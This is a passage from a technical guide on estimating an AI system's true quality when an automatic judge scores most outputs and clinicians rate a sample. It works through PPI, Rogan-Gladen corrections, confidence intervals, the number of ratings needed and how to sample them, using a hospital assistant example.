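[*h*(1 − *h*) − 2λC + λ²V]/n + λ²V/N

where V is the variance of the function's verdicts and C is their covariance with the clinicians' verdicts. The variance is lowest when

λ = C / [V × (1 + n/N)]

In the rated sample, 66.5% of answers passed both the function and the clinicians' review, so C is 0.665 − 0.70 × 0.785, or 0.1155. V is 0.785 × 0.215, or 0.169. The best weight is therefore 0.62, the estimate is 70.9%, and the standard error is 2.6 points. The hospital would need about 300 clinician ratings to reach that precision without the function.

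A more intuitive calculation gives the same figure. Clinicians passed 133 of the 157 rated answers that the function passed (84.7%) and 7 of the 43 that it failed (16.3%). Across all 2,200 answers, the function passed 1,757 and failed 443. If clinicians passed answers in these two groups at the same rates, they would pass about 1,561 in total, or 70.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods are equivalent for pass/fail verdicts in large samples. It also proves that no standard estimator can do better without further assumptions.

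### Why a correction can be less precise than the ratings alone

All three corrections start from the clinicians' 70% and adjust it because the function passed 80% of the unrated answers but only 78.5% of the rated ones. They differ in how much of that 1.5-point gap they add.

| Method | Weight on the difference | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human ratings alone | 0 | 70.0% | 3.2 points | 63.6% to 76.4% |
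| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | 0.62 | 70.9% | 2.6 points | 65.8% to 76.1% |
| PPI | 1 | 71.5% | 2.9 points | 65.9% to 77.1% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.82 | 72.7% | 4.3 points | 64.3% to 81.1% |

The difference is informative because if the rated sample has slightly more answers that the function fails, it probably has slightly more bad answers too, so the clinicians' 70% is probably a little low. But the difference is also noisy, with a standard error of about 3 points. A small weight uses the information and adds little noise. Above the best weight, the estimate becomes less precise, and at twice the best weight (here 1.24) it is no more precise than the ratings alone.

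Rogan-Gladen's weight is 1/J, which is never below 1 and grows quickly as the function gets worse, reaching 5 when J is 0.2. PPI's weight is always 1, which is too high if the function is poor. If the hospital's function rated each answer by coin toss, PPI's standard error would be 4.9 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than human ratings alone. With unlimited unrated answers and equal sensitivity and specificity, both rates must be above about 85%, and whether Rogan-Gladen is more precise still depends on the true pass rate. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The hospital's function is not accurate enough, and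 its Rogan-Gladen estimate would have a standard error of about 4 points even with unlimited unrated answers.

Tuning the weight avoids the problem in large samples because the best weight for a useless function is zero. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the method, therefore states that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but this is true only as the number of ratings grows. The team has to estimate the weight from the same scarce ratings, so the estimate can be wrong when there are few of them.

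Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of this in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed scores and a very large unrated set, tuned PPI beats the ratings alone only if the correlation between human and automatic scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.24 with 20 ratings and 0.07 with 200. Pass/fail verdicts aren't normally distributed, but the hospital's correlation of 0.61 is so far above the threshold that this hardly matters.

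Using the same ratings twice can also bias the estimate slightly and make its interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, intervals based on 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. The remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the ratings in half, calculates the weight on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. This removes the bias but raises the correlation threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for 20 ratings and 0.10 for 200.

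### The disagreement over method

Chen and colleagues recommend PPI++, while Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen although they acknowledge that it can be less precise.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that tuned PPI (PPI++) is at least as precise as PPI. They tested this on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating a random tenth of each dataset (41 to 49 choices) as the rated sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval for a model's win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

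Lee and colleagues consider rated samples that come from a different population than the unrated outputs. For example, a team may have collected its ratings months earlier, or included extra failures to study the judge's mistakes. Rogan-Gladen then requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets. PPI requires the average gap between judge and human ratings to be the same, and that gap changes whenever the pass rate does.

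Suppose the hospital's 200 ratings came from an earlier period, and the assistant has since got worse, so that clinicians would now pass only half of its answers. If it makes the same kinds of mistake more often, Rogan-Gladen correctly estimates the new pass rate and the other methods don't. If instead medication questions have grown from 40% to 80% of the log, the function's overall specificity falls, because it misses most bad answers to those questions.

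| What has changed | True pass rate | Ratings alone | Tuned PPI | PPI | Rogan-Gladen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More mistakes of the same kinds | 50.0% | 70.0% | 63.2% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| More medication questions | 65.0% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 72.7% | 74.8% |

In the second case, Rogan-Gladen has the largest error, and all three corrections are worse than leaving the old ratings alone. The same could happen if new answers were longer or written in a style the judge scores more highly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest estimating the error rates separately for each type of output, correcting each group, and combining the results. For the hospital, this would recover the true 65%, but the specificity for each group would be estimated from only 30 bad answers.

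Rogan-Gladen also fails if a team uses the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs to rate. Suppose the hospital had rated 100 answers that the function passed and 100 that it failed. Bad answers that the function caught would be overrepresented, so its specificity would appear to be 0.85, and Rogan-Gladen would give a pass rate of 94%. The calculation with 84.7% and 16.3% would still give 71%, because it treats the two groups separately.

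In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared Rogan-Gladen with their own method, rather than with PPI, both when the rated sample matched the test set and when it didn't. Their method uses the rated sample to predict the human score from the judge score. When the two sets matched, the typical error was 0.9 points for their method and 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen. When they changed the share of positive labels in the rated sample to 30% or 70% but kept the test set at 51%, their method was off by 14 points and Rogan-Gladen by less than one.

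The choice therefore depends mainly on how the team selected its rated sample. If it drew the sample at random from the outputs it wants to describe, the 1.5-point difference can only be due to chance, and it makes sense to discount it as tuned PPI does. If the sample came from elsewhere, the difference may reflect a real change in quality, and dividing by J restores it to full size. The hospital drew its 200 answers at random, so it should report 70.9%.

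An impossible result from the Rogan-Gladen formula can be a sign that the error rates don't apply. The hospital's function should pass between 40% and 95% of answers, however good the assistant is. If it passed 97%, the formula would give 104%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of an agent's work, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in it. The formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less, so the human review is the only evidence of how common defects are.

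### Intervals that include both sources of uncertainty

A common mistake is to calculate the interval from the unrated answers alone. For the raw pass rate of 80%, that gives 78.2% to 81.8%, which looks precise but excludes all four estimates in the table. Correcting the estimate but treating the sensitivity and specificity as known also makes the interval too narrow. The Rogan-Gladen interval would be 6 points wide instead of 17. About 86% of that estimate's variance comes from the 200 rated answers, and over half comes from the specificity, which is estimated from only 60 of them.

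The variance formulas above already include both samples. To adjust for small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate the sensitivity and the specificity, and about two of each to the counts for the unrated answers. Without this adjustment, a function that passed all of ten good answers would have an estimated sensitivity of 1, with no uncertainty. For the hospital, the adjusted interval is 64.2% to 81.3%, almost the same as before. In Lee and colleagues' Chatbot Arena tests, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

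The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no variance formula:

1. Draw 200 rated answers at random from the rated sample, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 2,000 unrated answers in the same way.
3. Calculate the estimate, including the weight or the error rates, from these draws.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If several answers concern the same patient, the hospital should resample patients instead of individual answers, because a mistake about one patient's note is likely to recur across those answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) takes this approach to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. A judge compared 65,704 pairs of comments, and people had labelled 164. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 papers and drew new values for the judge's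 sensitivity and specificity. The interval still depends on the untested assumption that these values hold when both comments come from people, because the labelled set included no such pairs.

An interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty may be too wide to be useful. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the scores of different versions of a system using 48 labelled examples for each version. The interval for the reported difference included zero, so the corrected estimate could not support a main finding.

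Sometimes a team only needs to test whether an application meets a target. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs that the feedback function flags, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty in both samples. Suppose the hospital wants evidence that fewer than 35% of the assistant's answers fail. If exactly 35% failed, the function would flag 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.35, or 24.3%, of answers. Allowing for uncertainty lowers the limit to 19.8%. The function flagged 20%, so the assistant narrowly fails the test.

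With the same data, tuned PPI estimates a failure rate of 29.1%, which is 2.3 standard errors below 35% and would meet the target. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that PPI is more likely than their own test to detect that a system meets its target. They prefer their test because it shows the judge's error rates, which helps a team decide whether to replace the judge. The hospital should choose its method before it sees the results.

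### Scales, win rates and rankings

PPI works unchanged for scores on a scale. Suppose the hospital also scores friendliness from 0 to 5, and the function averages 4.2 on the unrated answers. In the rated sample, the function averages 4.1 and people average 3.6, a difference of 0.5. The estimate is therefore 4.2 − 0.5, or 3.7.

The tuned weight also works, but it may no longer be the most precise choice because it assumes a straight-line relationship between human and judge scores. People may rate answers that the judge scored 2 and 3 almost the same, but rate those it scored 4 much higher. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the average human score for each judge score separately, or fitting a smooth curve. In their simulations, all the corrected methods gave valid intervals, but the flexible methods gave narrower ones when the relationship was curved.

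The Rogan-Gladen correction extends to rating scales if we replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each score to outputs of each true score. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme scores when it sorted 1,000 papers into six categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". On average, the judge put 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged. A correction based on 200 labelled papers brought the estimate to 265. A six-point scale has 30 separate error rates to estimate, so rare scores may have too few labelled examples, and a team may have to merge categories.

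Turning a judge's score into a pass or fail also discards information. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used a judge with a J of about 0.41 to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Their method, which used the judge's original scores, gave intervals that extended 1.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 13.5 points for Rogan-Gladen.

For a win rate, θ is the share of pairs in which people prefer the first answer, and the judge's verdict is whether it picks the first answer. All the formulas above then apply.

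Ranking measures are harder to estimate because people judge single results, while the measure is calculated for a whole search query. For example, Precision@K, a standard measure for search engines, is the share of a query's top K results that are relevant. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extends PPI to this case. The judge gives each of the top K results a probability of being relevant. The method then calculates the measure for every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results and averages these values, weighted by the probability of each pattern. With four results there are only 16 patterns, even if the search covers millions of products. For Precision@K, this average equals the mean of the four probabilities, but the full calculation would also work for measures such as whether at least one result is relevant.

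They first tested the method on a public dataset of Amazon searches, where the true Precision@4 was 89.7%. With 30 labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 4.45 for what appears to be the same set-up, which would mean no improvement, and 3.45 with only 300 extra queries.

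The researchers then used the method before a product launch. Customers of an Amazon shopping app in India often mixed Hindi and English in their searches, so the team had a language model rewrite the queries in standard English. One version translated them and corrected errors, and the other did the same but kept Indian terms such as "kurti". Domain experts spent two hours labelling the results of 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged another 8,400.

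| Estimated Precision@4 | No rewriting | Simple version | Version preserving Indian terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge alone (average probability) | 74.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| PPI | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

(The company shifted these figures to hide the true level.) In an A/B test with real customers, daily sales rose by 4.07% with the simple version and 1.74% with the other. PPI had ranked the two versions in the same order, unlike the uncorrected judge.

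But the 100 human labels alone had given the same order, and by a wider margin, so the result doesn't show that the team needed PPI. The PPI estimates for the top result and the top two also slightly favoured the version that did worse. Those differences, of 0.2 points or less, may well have been due to chance, but so may the 0.9-point lead at four results. The study shows that PPI is practical under time pressure, but is much weaker evidence that using it leads to better choices than using the human labels alone.

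In principle, the hospital could use the same approach to estimate the share of supported claims per answer. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) mentions this kind of measure as a possible use but notes that nobody has tested the method on it.

### When only limits on the errors are known

A team that does not know its judge's error rates well enough to correct with single values can calculate the range of pass rates consistent with what it does know. The 95% intervals for the hospital's function are about 0.90 to 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.47 to 0.71 for specificity. Putting the ends of these intervals into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives pass rates from 60% to 84%. This range is wider than the 64% to 81% above because it allows both error rates to take extreme values at once.

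*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) recommends such ranges when a team has several judges but no human labels for the outputs being evaluated. Older methods infer each judge's error rate from the judges' disagreements, much as data programming does for labeling functions, and typically assume that the judges make mistakes independently. Without that assumption, agreement between judges can't determine the true rate, and limits on the judges' errors have to come from other evidence, usually human ratings of similar outputs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) advises teams to correct a score only if the rated sample covers the outputs being evaluated and the judge is informative, and otherwise to report a range.

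Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get a single estimate by finding the combination of pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the human and automatic verdicts most likely. They limit the error rates to a 75% interval calculated from the rated sample, which prevents implausible error rates when there are few ratings. If the true rates lie outside these limits, the estimate is biased, but the researchers accept this in return for less random variation.

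Their method reduced the mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation, by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and set limits for each group. The reductions were largest when there were few human labels. The basic version would leave the hospital's estimate at 70.9%, because the most likely sensitivity and specificity without limits, 0.95 and 0.58, already fall within the 75% intervals.

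### Informal ways of combining the scores

Teams often combine human and automatic scores without these formulas. The hospital could average its two pass rates and report 75%, but that would only halve the function's bias. It could instead use the clinicians' verdict where there is one and the function's verdict everywhere else. That gives (140 + 1,600) / 2,200, or 79.1%, which is close to the function's own 80% because the function judges 2,000 of the 2,200 answers. Both methods treat the ratings as extra scores, but the ratings are valuable mainly because they reveal the function's errors.

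Another habit is to use the human ratings only to validate the judge, and to report only the judge's scores. A team might write that its judge agreed with clinicians on 84.5% of answers and that the assistant passed 80%. Both statements would be true, but readers couldn't tell from them that the clinicians' own pass rate was 70%. Landesberg and Narayan call this practice ubiquitous but statistically unsound. In their main benchmark, which used a stronger language model in place of human raters, 95% intervals based on uncorrected judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

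More automatic scores make the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong number. With 20,000 unrated answers, the hospital would report 80%, give or take 0.6 points. The correction needs no new ratings, since it uses the 200 that the team already paid for to validate the function.

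## How many human ratings are needed and which outputs to rate

With 200 clinician ratings and 2,200 scored answers, the hospital knows its assistant's pass rate to within about 5 points. Suppose it wants a narrower margin next time and has to tell the clinicians in advance how long their part will take. The number of ratings it needs depends mainly on how well the feedback function predicts the clinicians' verdicts, and less on which answers they rate.

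### A formula for the number of ratings

Kim treats an evaluation as a two-stage study. The feedback function scores every output, and then people rate a sample of them, for which the team sets each output's chance of selection beforehand. Because the team knows these chances, it can correct for them exactly, and the estimate stays valid even if the function predicts human ratings badly. If every output has the same chance, Kim's method is in effect the tuned PPI of the previous section.

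Let n* be the number of ratings the team would need if it had no automatic scores. For a pass rate near 70% and a margin of 4.5 points either way, n* is 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.045², or about 400. Let N be the number of scored outputs, n the number that people rate, σ² the variance of the human ratings and ρ the correlation between human and automatic scores. The variance of the combined estimate is then

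σ²/N + (1/n − 1/N) × σ²(1 − ρ²)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N outputs. The second is the penalty for rating only n of them. It shrinks as ρ² rises, because 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the automatic scores leave unexplained. To match the precision of n* ratings, the sum has to equal σ²/n*. Solving for n gives

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

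As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and n falls towards n*(1 − ρ²), so more automatic scores can't reduce n below that value.

The hospital's correlation is 0.61, so ρ² is about 0.38 (0.3764 before rounding). Its 200 ratings are worth about 304 without the function. The cost of greater precision looks like this:

| Margin of error | Ratings without the function | With 2,200 scored answers | Floor |
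| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±5 points | 323 | 213 | 201 |
| ±4.5 points | 400 | 268 | 249 |
| ±3 points | 896 | 660 | 559 |

In the middle row, the function saves 132 ratings, or 22 hours at 10 minutes per rating, and scoring the whole log costs about $110. Scoring ten times as many answers would add little, since the hospital's 200 ratings would then be worth 319 ratings instead of 304.

In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) present GLIDE, an open-source library that reports this figure, the "effective sample size", with each estimate. In their simulation with a correlation of 0.9, 500 human labels and 1,000 automatic ones were worth roughly 1,100 human labels, and Kim's formula gives 1,087. They also tested a judge on 568 conversations that experts had labelled as safe or risky. The judge overstated the share of risky conversations by about 13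 points, but its correlation with the experts was 0.59, so by the formula 100 expert labels would be worth about 140. A constant bias doesn't reduce the saving, because the human ratings remove it, but errors that are hard to predict do.

### Planning before the correlation is known

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated how many human ratings a judge saves at different values of ρ². At 0.4, using the judge was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human ratings, and at 0.6 about 2.3 times as many. At 0.2, the gain was only 6% in the worst case, and Arawjo advises against using a judge when ρ² is lower than that. For pass/fail verdicts, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, almost exactly that of the hospital's function. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each version being compared.

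The team needs ρ² to plan how many ratings to collect, but it can't estimate ρ² without some ratings. A pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 30 trial answers showed a correlation of 0.61, the true ρ² could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.64. Even the hospital's 200 ratings leave a range of about 0.27 to 0.48. If ρ² were 0.27, the hospital would need 307 ratings, not 268, to match the precision of 400. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or trying several. The team shouldn't estimate ρ² from the trial answers that the developers used to adjust the function.

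A team with a fixed budget can ask instead what share of the outputs people should rate. According to Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, the best share for ordinary PPI is

√[(cost of a score / cost of a rating) × E / (σ² − E)]

where E is the average squared difference between the automatic and the human score. For the hospital, E is 31/200, or 0.155, and σ² is 0.21. If a clinician's rating costs $20 and a score costs 5 cents, the best share is 8.4%. The hospital rated 9.1% of its log, so it was close. If E comes near σ², the formula no longer applies, and the team should have people rate everything it evaluates and drop the function.

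### Agreement, bias and rankings

All the savings above depend on ρ², and there is reason to expect it to be modest when a language model judges a model at least as good as itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a pass/fail evaluation with three numbers: the share *b* of outputs that truly pass, the judge's sensitivity *p* and its specificity *q*. The judge's verdicts match the true ones at a rate of *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*, which only loosely limits the bias in its estimated pass rate.

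With 85% agreement, the bias can reach 15 points in either direction if all the errors go the same way. The judge could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so it might rank them wrongly even if one were almost 30 points better. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the right order in such cases, agreement would have to exceed 99% for every model.

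That is the worst case, but there is a plausible way for rankings to go wrong. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Models A and B also get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 and B gets 15. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model:

| | True score | Score by the judge's answers |
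| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses under these conditions, and cite evidence that a better classifier usually does get right most of what a worse one gets right. They found a milder version of this reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ranking of ten leading models changed considerably when they were scored against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right. The ranking stayed almost the same with a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random.

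### Why a judge seldom saves more than half the ratings

Human ratings can remove the judge's bias, so the remaining question is how many human ratings the judge saves. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when scores are pass/fail and the outputs to rate are chosen at random, no unbiased method that uses only the human and judge scores is more precise than optimally tuned PPI. One human rating combined with the judge's scores can therefore be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human ratings alone, or 1.6 for the hospital. This limit is Kim's floor in another form.

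Their main theorem shows that if a judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs that pass, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human ratings needed. An example with 100 outputs, 95 of them good, shows why. A judge with 95% agreement makes five errors, as many as there are bad outputs. Even if it catches all five bad outputs, it must also fail five good ones, so half the outputs it fails are good.

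| Bad outputs caught | Good outputs failed | Agreement | ρ² | Most that one rating can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 95 | 95% | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 95 | 95% | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 95% | 0 | 1.0 |

The judge in the last row passes everything and saves nothing, although its agreement is as high as the others'.

On MMLU, the researchers scored a model's answers against the key and then against a judge model's own answers. From the correlation between the two scores, they calculated the largest share of labels the judge could save. It was less than half, often much less, except when the best judges of the time assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, experts and GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot answers. Using GPT-4's verdicts reduced the number of expert verdicts needed by nearly half in some cases, but never by more. Replacing the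 judge's single answer on MMLU with the probability it gave to each answer increased the savings, but Llama 3.1 405B still saved less than half the labels when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer judge may save more on the same test. The theorem doesn't depend on the models, so the limit still applies if judges and the models they assess improve together.

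### When the limit does not apply

The condition compares agreement with the pass rate, so it fails whenever the judge makes fewer errors than the application does. This can happen when a strong judge checks a small, cheap model, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised checker. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to such judges. If the judge makes half as many errors as the application, the limit rises from two to four. The theorem also covers only unbiased estimates, so a method that accepts a little bias, such as Shen and colleagues', could in principle save more.

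For the hospital, agreement is 84.5% and the pass rate is 70%, so the limit of two doesn't apply. The function still saves less than that, because it misses so many bad answers. It will also save less as the assistant improves, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

| Clinicians' pass rate | Agreement | ρ² | Most that one rating can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 84.5% | 0.38 | 1.6 |
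| 90% | 91.5% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 93.3% | 0.20 | 1.25 |

At 95%, the function would make more errors than the assistant, and the theorem would apply. A function that was good enough for an early version of the assistant may hardly be worth running on a later one unless the developers also improve the function.

### Rating some groups more than others

So far, every output has had the same chance of being rated. If the feedback function predicts human ratings well for some kinds of output and badly for others, rating the kinds it predicts badly adds more information. A fixed number of ratings gives the most precise estimate when each kind, or stratum, receives a share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its prediction errors.

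Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The target is the precision of 200 human ratings. The smallest design that meets this target uses 94 ratings, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Another design also meets it but uses 195 ratings, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second. It needs more because it takes most of its ratings from the group where the judge's scores need little correction.

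Planning by group mainly helps the team avoid a bad allocation like the second design, which nobody would choose on purpose. If the team rates both groups at the same rate, the formula gives about 101 ratings, only seven more than the best uneven design. In Kim's wider comparison, the saving over a uniform rate was at most 12.9%, with ρ² at 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was about 2%.

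The hospital's figures are similar. On medication questions, ρ² is 0.21, compared with 0.57 on all other questions. The rule would divide the next 200 ratings equally between the two groups, although medication questions make up only 40% of the log. With a separate correction for each group, the equal split would save about eight ratings compared with a proportional 80/120 split.

When an evaluation samples some groups of outputs at a higher rate than others, the overall pass rate has to be weighted. Suppose clinicians passed 62.5% of 100 medication answers and 75% of 100 other answers. The plain average is 68.8%, but medication answers make up 40% of the hospital's log and other answers make up 60%, so the weighted pass rate is 70%. Weighting each rating by the number of logged answers it represents, 8.8 for a medication answer and 13.2 for any other, gives the same result.

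*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines stratified sampling with PPI. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows when dividing outputs into groups helps. The gain is largest when the function's average error differs between groups, for example when it scores answers about medication too leniently but scores other answers accurately. Outputs belong in the same group if the function errs on them in the same way, even if they differ in quality. A team can form the groups after the function has scored the outputs, and can even base them on the scores, as long as it hasn't yet seen the human ratings.

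The limit of two usually holds within individual groups too, and always does in a group that meets the theorem's condition. Dorner and colleagues checked all 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, one label was worth more than two in no subject. When those models judged GPT-4, one label was worth more than two in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other.

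### Using the scores to choose what people rate

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested these ideas on datasets where people had already judged every output. They hid the human judgements, revealed only those that each method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the result from all the judgements. Three datasets contained people's preferences between answers. In a fourth, people had checked answers from 19 question-answering systems against cited evidence.

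The simplest method did very well. It sorts the outputs into ten groups by automatic score, has people rate the same share of each group, and averages their ratings, weighted by group size. On the preference data, ignoring the scores gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than this method did. Adding a PPI-style correction afterwards helped little. Even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1% to 5%, because grouping the outputs had already captured most of the information in the scores.

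Shifting ratings towards groups whose automatic scores suggested more uncertainty was riskier. Across the 19 systems, its effect on the error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the top group had automatic scores of almost 1, so the method cut its ratings from 25 to 5, but people found only 77% of the group's answers supported. Human ratings are most useful for groups like this, where the automatic scores indicate high confidence but are often wrong.

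A pilot should reveal such groups, but the pilots in these tests were small and noisy. Allocations based on pilot ratings did worse than those based on scores alone for all 19 systems. Averaging the two did better than scores alone for 17 systems, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value as little as 88% of the time.

Other methods give each output its own chance of selection. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this chance should be proportional to the square root of the automatic score's expected squared error for that output, up to a maximum of 1. The estimate then divides each correction by the output's chance of selection, so a correction to an output with a 10% chance counts ten times. Errors in the automatic score can't be corrected for outputs that have no chance of selection. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one recent method of this type did better than random selection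 within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but better than the simple grouped average for only four.

They recommend starting with equal sampling rates within score groups. The hospital's function gives only a pass or a fail, so there are two groups, and about 160 of 200 ratings would go to answers that pass. Clinicians disagree with 15% of the function's passes and 16% of its failures, so ratings in both groups are about equally informative, and the hospital has no reason to sample either group at a higher rate.

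### Why suspicious outputs alone mislead

Reviewers often prefer to read the outputs that the function flagged, but the application's overall quality can't be estimated from those alone. If the hospital's clinicians rated only answers that the function failed, they would pass about 16% of them. If they rated 100 answers that the function failed and 100 that it passed, a plain average would put the pass rate at about 50%, whereas weighting the two groups by their shares of the log gives 71%.

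Weighting can't fix a sample that contains only flagged answers, because none of the ratings cover unflagged ones. Arawjo therefore treats random selection as a requirement of the correction. A team can still rate a larger share of the suspicious outputs if it also rates a random sample of the others and records how many it drew from each group.

### When the harm is rare

Suppose the assistant has given 10,000 answers, and the hospital wants to know how many contain harmful advice. It uses the harmlessness classifier at the higher threshold of 0.5, which flags 300 answers. Clinicians rate a random sample of 150 of these and another of 300 from the remaining 9,700.

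| | Answers | Rated | Harmful among those rated | Estimated harmful in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 300 | 150 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 450 | 30 | 60 |

The estimate is 60 harmful answers in 10,000, or 0.6%. The share of flagged answers (3%) would have overstated the rate by a factor of five, and the plain average of the ratings (30/450, or 6.7%) would have overstated it by a factor of eleven.

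But the 9,700 unflagged answers could include harmful ones even if a sample of 300 contains none. If 1% of the unflagged answers were harmful, a sample of that size would still contain no harmful answers about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 1%, or 3 divided by the number of ratings (the rule of three). At that limit, 97 harmful answers would have been missed. Adding the 60 harmful answers that were flagged would bring the rate to about 1.6%.

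The classifier probably missed some harmful answers, since it caught only 6 of the 10 in the trial at this threshold. If it caught the same share here, it missed about 40 in addition to the 60 it caught, and the true rate is 1%. A sample of 300 would include none of those 40 about 29% of the time.

The usual formula for the standard error gives an interval from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is far too narrow because the formula assumes no uncertainty about the unflagged answers when their ratings don't vary. For the same reason, a rule that assigns ratings by observed variation would assign every further rating to the flagged answers. Yet rating the remaining 150 flagged answers would hardly lower the upper limit. To bring it down to 1%, clinicians would have to rate about 730 unflagged answers in total and find no harm in any of them. A single harmful answer among the first 300 would represent 32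 others like it and raise the estimate from 0.6% to 0.9%.

Random sampling is impractical for much rarer harms. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers would probably not appear in this log, but an assistant that gave a million answers would produce it about ten times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody observed during development can become prominent at that scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes drawing outputs from a second model that produces the harm more often, then weighting them to estimate how often the original model produces it. The weights work on the same principle as those for flagged answers. But the estimate depends on an automatic judge's standard of harm, which people would still have to check.

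## How errors and disagreement in human ratings limit the result

All the corrections so far adjust the function's pass rate towards the clinicians' verdicts. The hospital's 70.9% therefore estimates the share of answers clinicians would pass, which may differ from the share the note supports. A hurried clinician may judge the same answer differently on another day, which is random noise. Clinicians may also consistently overlook the same kind of mistake, which is systematic error. Or they may rate something the hospital didn't mean to measure, such as how professional an answer sounds. More ratings reduce the effect of random noise but don't fix the other two problems.

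### Random noise and the ceiling on correlation

Imagine that every clinician in the hospital rated the same answer. Let T be the share who would pass it, and let Y be the verdict of one clinician picked at random (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). Then Y = T + E, where E is noise that averages zero for each answer. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from T:

R = Var(T) / Var(Y)

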